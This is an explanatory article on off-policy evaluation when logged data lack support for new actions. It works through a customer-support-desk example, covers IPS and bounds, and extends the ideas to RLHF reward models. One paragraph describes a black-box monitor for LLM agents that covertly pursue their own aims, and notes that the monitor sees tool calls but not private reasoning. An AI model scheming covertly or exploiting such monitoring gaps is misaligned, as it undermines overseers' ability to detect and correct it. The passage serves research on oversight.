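# How offline evaluators judge actions missing from their data

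## What past data can say about an action nobody took

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made under a different rule. A hospital with records of the treatments its doctors chose may want to know how the same patients would have fared under another protocol. An online shop may want to rate a new recommender before showing it to customers. Running the new rule for a few weeks would answer the question directly, but a bad rule can lose money while it runs, and in medicine it can harm patients. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) add in *Exploration Scavenging* that a company may want to compare far more candidate rules than it could try out.

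Past data tends to lack the actions needed to evaluate a new rule, since a new rule is often interesting because it does something the old one never did.

### The contextual bandit

The usual mathematical setting is the contextual bandit. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them learns only about the arm pulled.) In the version described by Langford and colleagues, each round begins with a random draw of a context, written $x$, and a reward for each action the decision-maker could take. The decision-maker sees only the context, picks an action $a$, and then sees the reward for that action but not for the others. For example, a doctor who prescribes one drug learns how the patient did on it, but not how the same patient would have done on another. The rounds are independent, so an action in one round has no effect on the context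 in the next.

A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each context, written $\pi(a \mid x)$. The logging policy, $\pi_0$, is the one whose past choices produced the data. The target policy, $\pi$, is the one that the evaluator has to score. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, work with a log in which each entry holds a context, an action, the reward that followed and the propensity, which is the probability that the logging policy gave to the action it took. The quantity to estimate is the target policy's value, its average reward if someone deployed it:

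$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, q(x,a)\Big],$$

where $q(x,a)$ is the mean reward of action $a$ in context $x$.

Half the queries at an imaginary customer-support desk concern billing and half concern technical faults. For some months, the desk has tossed a fair coin for every query to decide whether to grant a refund or walk the customer through troubleshooting. It has never offered a call-back from a specialist. The reward is 1 if the customer reports the problem solved and 0 otherwise, so the mean reward is the share of problems reported solved.

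| Mean reward | Refund | Troubleshooting | Call-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing query | 0.8 | 0.3 | never offered |
| Technical query | 0.2 | 0.7 | never offered |

The coin-tossing policy solves half of all problems. The desk's manager now proposes a target policy that gives billing queries a call-back 60% of the time and a refund 40% of the time, and always troubleshoots technical ones. Write $c$ for the mean reward of calling back a billing customer. The value of the proposal is then

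$$V(\pi) = 0.5\,(0.6\,c + 0.4 \times 0.8) + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.51 + 0.3\,c.$$

With enough records, an analyst can read every number in that expression off the log except $c$.

### Support, and why it runs out

The support of a logging policy in a given context is the set of actions to which it gave positive probability there. Sachdeva and colleagues say that a logging policy has full support for a target policy if, in every context, it gave positive probability to every action the target policy might take there. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires positive probability on every action in every context, whatever the target policy does. The support desk's logging policy lacks full support under either definition. Billing queries are half the traffic and the manager would answer 60% of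 them with a call-back, so the log has no data on 30% of the target policy's choices.

Ordinary systems fail in the same way. Sachdeva and colleagues point to recommenders with large catalogues of films or music, where the logging policy may give only a small percentage of the items any chance of being recommended. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, study a Japanese online marketplace that uses a fixed formula to decide which customers receive a coupon. Because the choice involves no randomness, each type of customer has exactly one supported action. An organisation could avoid this problem by trying every action at random, but Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) observe in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* that ethics or cost may rule this out when some actions are undesirable.

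An action has support if the desk had any chance of choosing it, even if the log contains no examples. If the desk offered a call-back to one customer in ten thousand, a log of five thousand queries would probably contain none, but a long enough log would eventually include some. If the probability were exactly zero, a longer log would not help. In practice the boundary is less clear. In *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, Cao (2026) sets it by hand, treating any probability below a chosen threshold as zero. Raising the threshold makes the estimate less noisy but more dependent on assumptions.

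### Three ways for a case to be new

A context-action pair can be missing from a log for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Sometimes the action is familiar and the context is new. Suppose the support desk opens in another country and starts to receive billing queries about a tax that no earlier customer mentioned. The desk has experience with refunds and might have granted many in response to this query, but the query never came up. When the mix of contexts changes but the reward for each context-action pair stays the same, statisticians call it covariate shift. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from missing actions, with its own methods.

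Sometimes the context and the action both appear in the data, but the logging policy never combined them. If the desk had called back technical customers but never billing ones, a call-back to a billing customer would be an unsupported action, even though the data would include call-backs to others. Another example, from Cao, is about what would happen to each patient on the newer weight-loss drugs if they stopped after six months. Many patients do stop, but those who lose a lot of weight early without side effects almost never do. Such patients are common, yet the records contain almost nothing about what happens when they stop.

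Sometimes the action appears nowhere in the log, as with call-backs at the desk as first described. Kishimoto and colleagues call an action "existing" if $\pi_0(a \mid x) > 0$ for at least one context and "new" if $\pi_0(a \mid x) = 0$ for every context. They call an action "deficient" if it has zero probability in at least one context, so every new action is also deficient. They single out new actions because these leave an analyst with no data to fit. If a deficient action was logged somewhere, the analyst can still fit a model of its reward to those records and apply it to the contexts where the action is missing. News articles and videos that come out after the log closes are common examples of new actions.

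### Two worlds with one log

A short proof shows that an evaluator cannot determine the value of a call-back from the log, even indirectly, no matter how large the log is.

Picture two worlds. In one, a call-back solves a billing problem 90% of the time, so $c = 0.9$. In the other it does so 10% of the time, and $c = 0.1$. Everything else agrees: the same customers, the same coin, the same rewards for refunds and troubleshooting. The probability of seeing any particular log of $n$ records is

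$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\,\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)\,p(r_i \mid x_i, a_i),$$

a product in which each record contributes the chance of its query, the chance of the desk's choice and the chance of the outcome given that choice. Since no record involves a call-back, $c$ enters none of the factors, and the product comes to the same number in both worlds. This holds for a hundred records and for a hundred million. An analyst who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely, and who applied Bayes' rule without error to the entire log, would finish exactly where she started.

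The manager's proposal, however, is worth 0.78 in the first world and 0.54 in the second. That difference is large enough to change the decision, because a simpler policy, refunding every billing query and troubleshooting every technical one, is worth 0.75 in both worlds. We can estimate the simpler policy's value from the log as precisely as we like.

Langford and colleagues call evaluation "hopeless" for an action that was never chosen, and they show that it can also fail when the logging policy takes every action often. Their example has two actions, 0 and 1, and a context that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The logging policy always plays the action whose number matches the context, so it takes each action half the time. It earns 0 in context 0 and 1 in context 1. The target policy always plays the other action. In one possible world these mismatched choices always earn 0, and in another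 they always earn 1. The two worlds produce identical logs, but the target policy's value differs between them by a full point, the largest difference possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. So without further assumptions, even plentiful data on an action in some contexts doesn't determine its value in a context where nobody took it. The paper avoids this problem by requiring a logging policy that chooses without looking at the current context. Every action then appears with every sort of context, and the estimate converges as long as each action appears often enough.

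Economists and statisticians call this problem a failure of identification. Narita and colleagues define a policy's value as identified if the joint distribution of contexts, actions and rewards in the log determines it uniquely. Even an infinite log would reveal only that distribution, so a value that is not identified cannot be learned by collecting a larger log. Khan and colleagues split the value of a target policy into a part that the log identifies and a part that it does not. For the desk, these are 0.51 and $0.3c$. Cao proves that when no patient of the relevant kind ever began the treatment strategy in question, the records rule out no values for the second part except those outside the possible range of outcomes.

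Any sharper answer therefore relies on an assumption from outside the data. Khan and colleagues assume that similar contexts have similar mean rewards. Natsubori and colleagues use logs from other sites, such as other hospitals, which helps if those sites resemble the one in question. Cao relies on a physiological model of weight change. Kishimoto and colleagues describe each action by its features and assume that rewards combine across features in a simple way.

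Narita and colleagues assume that the difference in mean reward between any two actions is the same in every context, which lets them apply a difference measured in one context to another. The support desk's log shows that this is false for the two logged actions, since the mean reward for refunds is 0.5 higher than for troubleshooting on billing queries and 0.5 lower on technical ones. The log can't show whether the assumption holds for call-backs. Even if it did, it wouldn't help to evaluate them, because the method needs rewards observed for an action in at least one context before it can estimate that action's rewards elsewhere.

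A learned evaluator, a model fitted to past judgments or outcomes to score context-action pairs, still scores any pair a user gives it, even when the data contain no example of that action. Cao warns of this problem in simulated patients, where an answer that the records support and one that is pure extrapolation "look identical in the output".

### Prompts, responses and scores

The same terms apply to language models with little adjustment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), a theoretical paper on this method, treats the language model as a policy, the prompt as the context and the response as the action. In a conversation, the prompt includes the dialogue so far. When the model works as an agent, running commands or calling other software, the action is its next step.

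The feedback looks different, however. People find it hard to put a number on the quality of a paragraph and much easier to say which of two paragraphs they prefer. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, therefore sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, a function that assigns a score to any response $y$ to any prompt $x$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

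$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the probability that one is preferred over the other is one half. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt would not change them. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero.

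Training is by maximum likelihood, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out: developers adjust the model's parameters until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other, this amounts to minimising

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\big).$$

If the model already scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scores the preferred response one point lower, the penalty is about 1.31, and training raises that response's score relative to the other's.

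The ranked pairs are therefore the reward model's log, and the logging policy is whatever model, or mixture of models and people, wrote the responses in them. The main difficulty is that the pairs cover very little of the space of possible responses. Strict support is seldom a problem, because a language model typically gives every possible string of text some positive probability, even if it is too small for the string to appear in any dataset anyone could collect. Halpern and colleagues describe the set of possible responses as effectively unbounded and the comparisons as sparse, so a reward model must generalise from the responses that annotators judged to responses they never saw, and separately from the prompts in the dataset to new prompts. It must also generalise from the annotators to everybody else. The two-worlds argument applies here too. Two reward functions that agree on every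 response in the training pairs incur the same total penalty, however much they differ elsewhere, so the design of the model and the details of its training determine which one is learned.

A monitor scores behaviour for signs of misconduct instead of for quality. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that covertly pursue their own aims, defines a monitor as a language model paired with a prompt that describes what to look for. The monitor receives a record of the user's requests, the agent's calls to outside tools and the results, and gives the run a whole-number suspicion score from 1 to 10. It does not see the agent's private reasoning, though monitors of other designs do. Developers can rely on the prompt alone or train the monitor on example runs, some honest and some not. If they train it, those examples are its log, and the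 agent being monitored is the target policy.

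## Reweighting the log, and bounding what it leaves out

An analyst who cannot run a new policy can reweight the old records until they resemble the ones that the new policy would have produced. If the target policy would choose an action twice as often as the logging policy did in the same context, each record of that action should count double. If it would choose the action half as often, each record should count half. Inverse propensity scoring, or IPS, applies this rule to every record and takes the average:

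$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Statisticians call the ratio $w_i$ an importance weight.

A short calculation shows why the average comes out right. In context $x$, the logging policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, and a record of that action contributes, on average, its weight times its mean reward. Summing over the actions that could appear in the log gives

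$$\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a \mid x)>0} \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,q(x,a) \;=\; \sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a \mid x)>0} \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a).$$

The propensities cancel. If the logging policy has full support for the target policy, the sum on the right includes every action the target policy might take, and its average over contexts is exactly the target policy's value. IPS is then unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true value over many logs. It requires the propensities but not a model of how good each action is.

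The support desk's log holds four kinds of record in equal numbers. The table shows how much each kind counts under the manager's proposal, which calls back 60% of billing customers, and under the simpler refund policy, which refunds every billing customer.

| Record | Mean reward | Weight for the refund policy | Weight for the manager's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, refund | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
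| Billing, troubleshooting | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical, refund | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical, troubleshooting | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |

For the refund policy, IPS converges to $0.25 \times 2 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 2 \times 0.7 = 0.75$, the policy's true value. For the manager's proposal, it converges to $0.25 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 2 \times 0.7 = 0.51$, which is below the true value in both of the worlds considered earlier (0.78 and 0.54).

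Even with full support, a single estimate can be far off. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, point out that the variance of IPS has no upper limit, because a tiny propensity in the denominator produces an enormous weight. Suppose the desk had called back one billing customer in ten thousand. Each such record would have a weight of $0.6 / 0.0001 = 6{,}000$. A log of five thousand queries has about a 78% chance of containing no call-back at all, and then the estimate is about 0.51. If the log contains a single call-back and it solved the problem, that one record adds 1.2 and brings the estimate to about 1.7, even though the share of problems solved can't exceed 1. These errors average out to the right answer over many logs, but someone with only one log can't rely on that. Analysts often cap the weights, which steadies the estimate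 but introduces some bias.

### The reward that IPS gives to an unsupported action

When the probability of a call-back is exactly zero, the rare record with the enormous weight never arrives, and the errors no longer average out. Sachdeva and colleagues give a formula for the bias that results. Writing $\mathcal{U}(x)$ for the set of unsupported actions in context $x$, it is

$$\text{bias} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a \in \mathcal{U}(x)} \pi(a \mid x)\, q(x,a)\Big].$$

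This is the part of the target policy's value that the earlier sum leaves out. Leaving it out has the same effect as giving every unsupported action a reward of zero. For the desk, the bias is $-0.3c$, where $c$ is again the mean reward of calling back a billing customer. A reader can't detect this bias from the output, because 0.51 looks like an ordinary estimate.

Whether a reward of zero is harsh or generous depends on how the analyst coded the rewards. Suppose the desk records 0 for a solved problem and −1 for an unsolved one, instead of 1 and 0. This subtracts one from every reward, so it should subtract one from every policy's value. The IPS estimate for the refund policy does fall by one, from 0.75 to −0.25, but the estimate for the manager's proposal falls by only 0.7, from 0.51 to −0.19. Zero is the best possible reward on the new scale, so IPS now scores every call-back as a success.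 Recoding the rewards therefore moves the proposal from well below the refund policy to slightly above it.

To measure how exposed a policy is to this problem, Sachdeva and colleagues define its support divergence from the logging policy, the share of its choices that have no support:

$$\mathcal{D}(\pi \mid \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a \in \mathcal{U}(x)} \pi(a \mid x)\Big].$$

For the manager's proposal this is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. They then consider a learner that scores every policy in some class, including the logging policy, and picks the one with the highest IPS score. Their theorem states that for some set of rewards, even with unlimited data, the learner can end up with a policy worse than the best one available by at least

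$$(r_{\max} - r_{\min}) \times \max_{\pi} \mathcal{D}(\pi \mid \pi_0),$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards. The proof gives the highest reward to every unsupported action and the lowest to every supported one. When rewards are never negative, no policy can then get a better IPS score than the logging policy, so the learner may stay with it and miss everything the untried actions had to offer.

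Negative rewards produce the opposite mistake. In the paper's example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, and a good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If at least 60% of the bad policy's choices are unsupported, the learner may pick it no matter how long the log is. For example, suppose the good policy has full support, and the bad one takes unsupported actions 60% of the time, each earning −1. Those actions contribute −0.6 to its value, and its other choices contribute −0.1. IPS replaces the −0.6 with zero, so both policies score −0.1. With a slightly larger unsupported share, the bad policy could score higher.

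### Dividing by the weights

Under full support, the importance weights have an average of 1 in a long log. In a short log the average drifts, and the estimate tends to drift with it. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of rewards that the desk received, so it can't fall outside their range as the 1.7 above did. Subtracting one from every reward also lowers the estimate by exactly one. It has a small bias in short logs, but it converges to the true value if the logging policy has full support.

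Statisticians already used the self-normalised estimator for other purposes. Swaminathan and Joachims proposed it for learning from logs because a learner that searches over many policies can pick one whose estimate is inflated by its weights. Their example, restated in terms of rewards, has $k$ contexts and $k$ actions, with a reward of 2 for the one right action in each context and 1 for any other. The logging policy chooses uniformly at random. If no context occurs twice in the log, some policy agrees with every logged choice, right or wrong, and every record has weight $k$ under that policy. With $k = 100$, its plain IPS estimate is at least 100, although no policy can earn more than 2. The self-normalised estimate stays between 1 and 2.

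Self-normalisation doesn't repair missing support, however. For the manager's proposal, the weights average $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 2 = 0.7$, so the self-normalised estimate converges to $0.51 / 0.7 \approx 0.73$. This amounts to giving call-backs the average reward of the supported part of the proposal. That guess is less extreme than zero, but the log contains no evidence for it. The estimate is 0.05 too low if call-backs solve 90% of billing problems and 0.19 too high if they solve 10%.

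Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected value of the average weight and the support divergence add up to 1. An average weight of 0.7 therefore suggests that about 30% of the target policy's choices are missing from the log, and the analyst can compute it using only the propensities that the desk recorded. The check works well if no propensity is very small. At the desk the smallest is 0.5, and their error bound implies that with five thousand records the average weight has more than a 99% chance of falling within 0.05 of its expected value. If the smallest propensity were 0.01, the same guarantee would require 2,500 times as many records.

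The average weight can't show whether the desk never offers a call-back or offers one to one customer in ten thousand, since a log with no call-backs gives about 0.7 in both cases. It also doesn't measure how good the missing actions are. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats a logging policy that involves no chance as the strictest case of deficient support. Every propensity in such a log is 1, so the average weight is the probability that the target policy would make the same choice as the logging policy.

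### Keeping to what the log supports

One remedy that Sachdeva and colleagues examine is to forbid unsupported actions, setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest to add up to 1. At the desk, refunds are the only supported part of the manager's plan for billing queries, so their probability rises from 40% to 100%, and the proposal turns into the refund policy. IPS can evaluate that policy without bias, but it isn't the one the manager asked about. The method also has to work out, for every new customer, which actions the logging policy would have supported. A company that has updated its system several times, each time learning from logs of earlier versions, has to keep and consult all the old versions.

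Another remedy restricts the policies rather than the actions, allowing only policies whose support divergence is at most some limit $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the desk could consider calling back up to 20% of its billing customers but not 60%. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bias of IPS can't exceed $\kappa$. To enforce the limit, the researchers add a constant $k$ to every logged reward, which raises a policy's IPS score by $k$ times its average weight. A fully supported policy gains $k$, while the manager's proposal gains only $0.7k$. Raising $k$ therefore pushes the learner towards supported actions, and each value of $k$ corresponds to some limit $\kappa$.

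They tested these methods on two datasets where they could check the answers. One was CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The photograph was the context, the label was the action, and the correct label earned a reward of 1. The logging policy was a neural network that they stopped training early, when it labelled only 57% of test images correctly. They set any probability below 0.01 to zero, and by concentrating probability on the likeliest labels, they left up to 81% of the labels without support. The other dataset came from credit-card records with 28 features each. They used 20 features as the context and the other eight as the rewards for eight actions.

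As more actions lost support, plain IPS learned worse policies on both datasets, and it did much worse when rewards ranged from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Forbidding unsupported actions also worked poorly and benefited least from more data; the researchers suspect that it often removed the best action. Restricting the policies worked well on both datasets and with both reward ranges. Doubly robust estimation, which combines IPS with predicted rewards, also did well, but it got worse when the researchers withheld input features from the reward model.

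To choose $k$, the researchers guessed the value of the unsupported actions from the supported actions that the logging policy chose least often. On CIFAR10, the resulting policies labelled 88.4% of test images correctly with 43% of the labels unsupported, and 84.7% with 81% unsupported. (These figures make sense only as accuracies, though the paper's caption calls them error rates.) Choosing $k$ using the full set of correct labels would have given 85.2% with 81% unsupported.

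A loss of under four points is encouraging, but a label without support for one photograph would normally have had support for others, so the network could learn what a truck looks like from photographs that the logging policy had labelled "truck". Kishimoto and colleagues conclude that methods built for deficient actions do not work for an action that never appears in the log.

Both remedies also change which policy is being evaluated. *DOLCE* (2025) observes that redefining the target so that the log supports it can be desirable, but is different from evaluating the original policy. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, mention a blunter description, "moving the goalposts". An estimate for a policy with fewer call-backs, or none, is of limited use if the manager wants to know about call-backs.

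### Reporting a range

The estimates so far all supply a value for call-backs without announcing it: 0 for IPS, 1 for IPS on the shifted scale, and about 0.73 for the self-normalised version. An analyst can instead report every value that the log leaves open. Khan and colleagues do this by starting from their split of the target policy's value:

$$V(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a \notin\, \mathcal{U}(x)} \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big]}_{\text{identified}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a \in\, \mathcal{U}(x)} \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big]}_{\text{not identified}}.$$

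IPS estimates the identified part correctly, so the desk's 0.51 is a sound estimate of that part alone. The remaining task is to find the lowest and highest values the other part could take.

If we assume only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, $c$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the proposal is worth between 0.51 and 0.81. Economists call such limits Manski bounds, after Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). Their width is the range of possible rewards times the support divergence, which here is $1 \times 0.3$. More data makes the estimates of the two ends more precise but does not bring the ends closer together. The two ends are the answers that IPS gives on the two reward scales, with 1 added to the result on the shifted scale.

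The refund policy's 0.75 falls inside this range, so the manager can't tell from the bounds which policy is better. The proposal beats the refund policy only if $0.51 + 0.3c > 0.75$, that is, if call-backs solve more than 80% of billing problems.

Until someone finds out the missing value, the manager needs a rule for choosing between a policy whose value is known and one whose value is known only within a range. Judging each policy by its worst case, a form of what the field calls pessimism, favours the refund policy. Sachdeva and colleagues note that a company is likely to have avoided an action it expected to go badly, which is some reason for caution. But Higbee (2022), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, points out that a manager following a worst-case rule would never adopt a new treatment unless it was certain to beat the old ones.

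Higbee prefers to minimise the largest possible regret, the gap between what a choice earns and what the best choice would have earned. For a billing query, the largest regret is 0.2 for a refund, if call-backs always work, and 0.8 for a call-back, if they never work, so this rule also keeps refunds. If refunds solved only 30% of billing problems, the largest regrets would be 0.7 for a refund and 0.3 for a call-back. Higbee's rule would then switch to call-backs, while the worst-case rule would still keep refunds.

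### Smoothness across contexts

Manski bounds allow any value on the reward scale, even if it means that nearly identical cases have very different outcomes. Suppose doctors have tried a drug only on patients up to the age of 60, and 60-year-olds have a mean outcome of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Manski bounds for 70-year-olds run from 0 to 1, but few doctors would take either extreme seriously. If they assume that the mean outcome changes by at most 0.01 per year of age, then it lies between 0.6 and 0.8 at 70, and between 0.5 and 0.9 at 80. The bounds keep widening with age until they are no tighter than the Manski bounds.

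Khan and colleagues build this idea into off-policy evaluation. They assume that, for each action, the mean reward of two contexts differs by at most $L$ times the distance between them, a condition that mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. For a context $x$ in which an action has no support, every context $x'$ in which it does have support provides a limit, and the analyst keeps the tightest:

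$$\max_{x'}\{q(x',a) - L\,d(x,x')\} \;\le\; q(x,a) \;\le\; \min_{x'}\{q(x',a) + L\,d(x,x')\}.$$

Averaging these limits over the target policy's unsupported choices gives a range for its value. Khan and colleagues prove that the analyst doesn't need to check whether the assumed rewards of any two unsupported contexts are consistent with each other, because a limit that passes through another unsupported context is never tighter than the direct one. This replaces a large optimisation problem with a simple formula. They also show that the range is as narrow as the assumption permits, since even an unlimited log would leave every value inside it possible.

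Choosing $L$ is difficult. An analyst can tell from the log that a value is too small, if rewards vary faster than that among the supported contexts, but not that it is large enough, because rewards may change faster outside those contexts. For example, a drug that older patients tolerate well up to 60 might become dangerous at 65. Khan and colleagues advise against committing to one value in advance. An analyst can instead start from the decision and ask how slowly rewards would have to change to justify it. If doctors would accept the drug for 70-year-olds only with a mean outcome of at least 0.65, they need to believe that the mean outcome falls by no more than 0.005 a year after 60, and they can debate that directly.

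Khan and colleagues tested the method in two studies that combined real data with simulated choices. The first used a yeast dataset with eight measurements per record and four classes. The action was a guess at the class, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. The target policy sampled its guesses from the probabilities of a fitted statistical model, and the logging policy used the same model but set every probability below 0.05 to zero. They drew 10,000 simulated logs of each size and counted how often the range contained the true value, to within 0.01.

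With 10,000 records per log, the Manski bounds succeeded 99.2% of the time and the smoothness bounds with $L = 5$ succeeded 98.4%. With $L = 2$, the smoothness bounds succeeded 9.5% of the time, because in almost nine logs out of ten the fitted rewards varied faster than the assumption allowed and the method could not produce a range. This contradiction was often not detected in smaller logs, and with 5,000 records $L = 2$ still succeeded 86% of the time. An assumption that is too strong can therefore be detected with a large log, at least where the log has support.

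The study also shows that the range is not a confidence interval. With 1,000 records, even the Manski bounds missed the true value a quarter of the time. Their only assumption holds by construction in this dataset, so sampling noise must have caused the misses. Koo and colleagues note that the method doesn't quantify this uncertainty and derive confidence intervals for a related set of bounds.

The other study used one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009. The context was a description of the user, the action was the article in the featured position, and the reward was a click. Yahoo had picked articles uniformly at random, so the researchers could estimate any policy's click rate directly and use that estimate as a check. They then discarded records to imitate a more selective logging policy. Under that policy, users who scored above 0.5 on one feature could see any article,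 while the rest saw only articles from the more promising half of the pool. The target policies lowered the cut-off to between 0.25 and 0.4, so they would have shown some users articles that the selective policy never showed them. This affected 4.3% to 16.8% of the data points.

With $L = 1$, the smoothness bounds were 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds at a cut-off of 0.4 and 73.5% narrower at 0.25. A model that predicted the missing clicks overestimated the policies' value, and its error grew as the cut-off moved away from 0.5. The bounds widened along with the error, as they should. For larger values of $L$, they consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data. Overlap is a weaker test than containing the true click rate, which nobody knows exactly. The researchers also use these data to illustrate their advice about $L$. A site that requires a click rate of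 at least 4.5% can justify adopting the policy with a cut-off of 0.3 from the log as long as $L$ is at most 0.5.

In the Yahoo study, the selective policy had shown every article that a target policy could show to at least some users. The log therefore contained click rates for each article, and the assumption was needed only to extend those rates to other users. A weaker assumption, that mean rewards change continuously across contexts but with no limit on how fast, would not extend them far. Narita and colleagues show that it identifies an action's mean reward at the edge of the region where the logging policy used that action. To go beyond that edge, they need their much stronger assumption that reward differences between actions are constant.

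### Smoothness across actions

Smoothness across contexts doesn't narrow the bounds for an action that appears nowhere in the log. The formula takes the tightest limit over all contexts in which the action has support, and a call-back has support in none. Its range therefore stays at 0 to 1, and the range for the manager's proposal stays at 0.51 to 0.81, whatever the value of $L$. Even with $L = 0$, the analyst would know that a call-back is equally useful for every query, but not how useful it is.

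If the desk had instead called back some technical customers and solved 60% of their problems, an analyst could assume that the success rate of any action differs by at most 0.1 between the two kinds of query. This would put $c$ between 0.5 and 0.7 and the proposal between 0.66 and 0.72, which would be enough to reject the proposal in favour of the refund policy. The assumption would be hard to defend, since the success rate of refunds differs by 0.6 between the two kinds. But the analyst would at least have an observed rate to start from and a log to test the assumption against.

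To say anything about a new action, the analyst has to assume that similar actions have similar rewards. This assumption is natural when the actions are amounts, such as doses. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) uses the term "smooth treatment response" for the assumption that the mean outcome changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of treatment. Suppose a trial finds a mean outcome of 0.6 at 10 milligrams and 0.7 at 20, and doctors believe that each milligram changes it by at most 0.03. For the untried dose of 15 milligrams, the result at 10 gives a range of 0.45 to 0.75, and the result at 20 gives 0.55 to 0.85. Both ranges must hold, so the mean outcome at 15 milligrams is between 0.55 and 0.75.

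Higbee uses assumptions about the shape of the response instead of its speed. In an experiment in rural Kenya, households were offered a connection to the electrical grid at one of four prices: 0, 15, 25 or 35 thousand shillings. Higbee considers fifteen prices, in steps of 2.5 thousand, eleven of which were untried. The analysis assumes that fewer households buy as the price rises and that the decline slows. In a made-up example, if 40% of households bought at 15 thousand and 20% at 25 thousand, the share at 20 thousand would lie between 20% and 40%. Because the decline slows, the share could not exceed the halfway point, 30%. Higbee uses bounds of this kind and the regret rule to calculate a policy that assigns more than 97% of people a price the experiment never offered. This figure comes from the calculation, not from a trial of the new prices, but it shows how much a planner can lose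 by considering only the actions in the data.

Koo and colleagues measure distance over actions and contexts together. They study mixtures of seven classes of pesticide among women in California's Salinas Valley. Exposure to several of these classes tends to rise and fall together, so a policy that lowers only some of them can produce combinations that hardly anyone in the data experienced. Their method bounds the outcome for such a combination by starting from a nearby case with good support, which may differ in the mixture, the woman's characteristics or both. The bounds widen as the distance grows. For one poorly supported reduction in exposure, their conclusion about whether it would affect the risk of high blood pressure differs from that of a standard analysis that ignores the lack of support.

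Unlike doses, prices and exposures, call-backs don't come with a scale. The analyst could assume that the success rate of call-backs on billing queries is within 0.1 of the rate for refunds, which would put $c$ between 0.7 and 0.9 and the proposal's value between 0.72 and 0.78. But refunds and troubleshooting differ by 0.5 on those queries, and the log contains no evidence that call-backs are closer to refunds than to troubleshooting. To measure the distance, the analyst would first have to describe each action by characteristics it shares with the others, such as whether the customer speaks to a person or receives money. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deficient Support Using Side Information* uses such additional information about actions to estimate the value of unsupported ones.

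## Predicting the reward of a new action from its features

Suppose the support desk's analyst describes every action by two features: whether the customer talks to a person, and whether the customer receives money. Troubleshooting and call-backs both involve a conversation and no money, while a refund involves only money. A model fitted to the log can predict the reward of any action, including a call-back, from the type of query and these two features. For a call-back to a billing customer, it predicts 0.3, the success rate of troubleshooting, because the features don't distinguish call-backs from troubleshooting.

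### Fitting a predictor and correcting it

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe two ways of using such a model. The direct method fits a reward predictor $\hat q(x,a)$ to the log and averages its predictions over the actions that the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

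These estimates usually vary less from log to log than those of IPS because no record gets a very large weight, but any error in the predictions carries over into the estimate. Suppose the desk's predictor is right about troubleshooting but predicts 0.7 instead of 0.8 for refunds on billing queries. With call-backs at 0.3, the direct method's estimate for the manager's proposal is $0.5\,(0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7) + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.58$.

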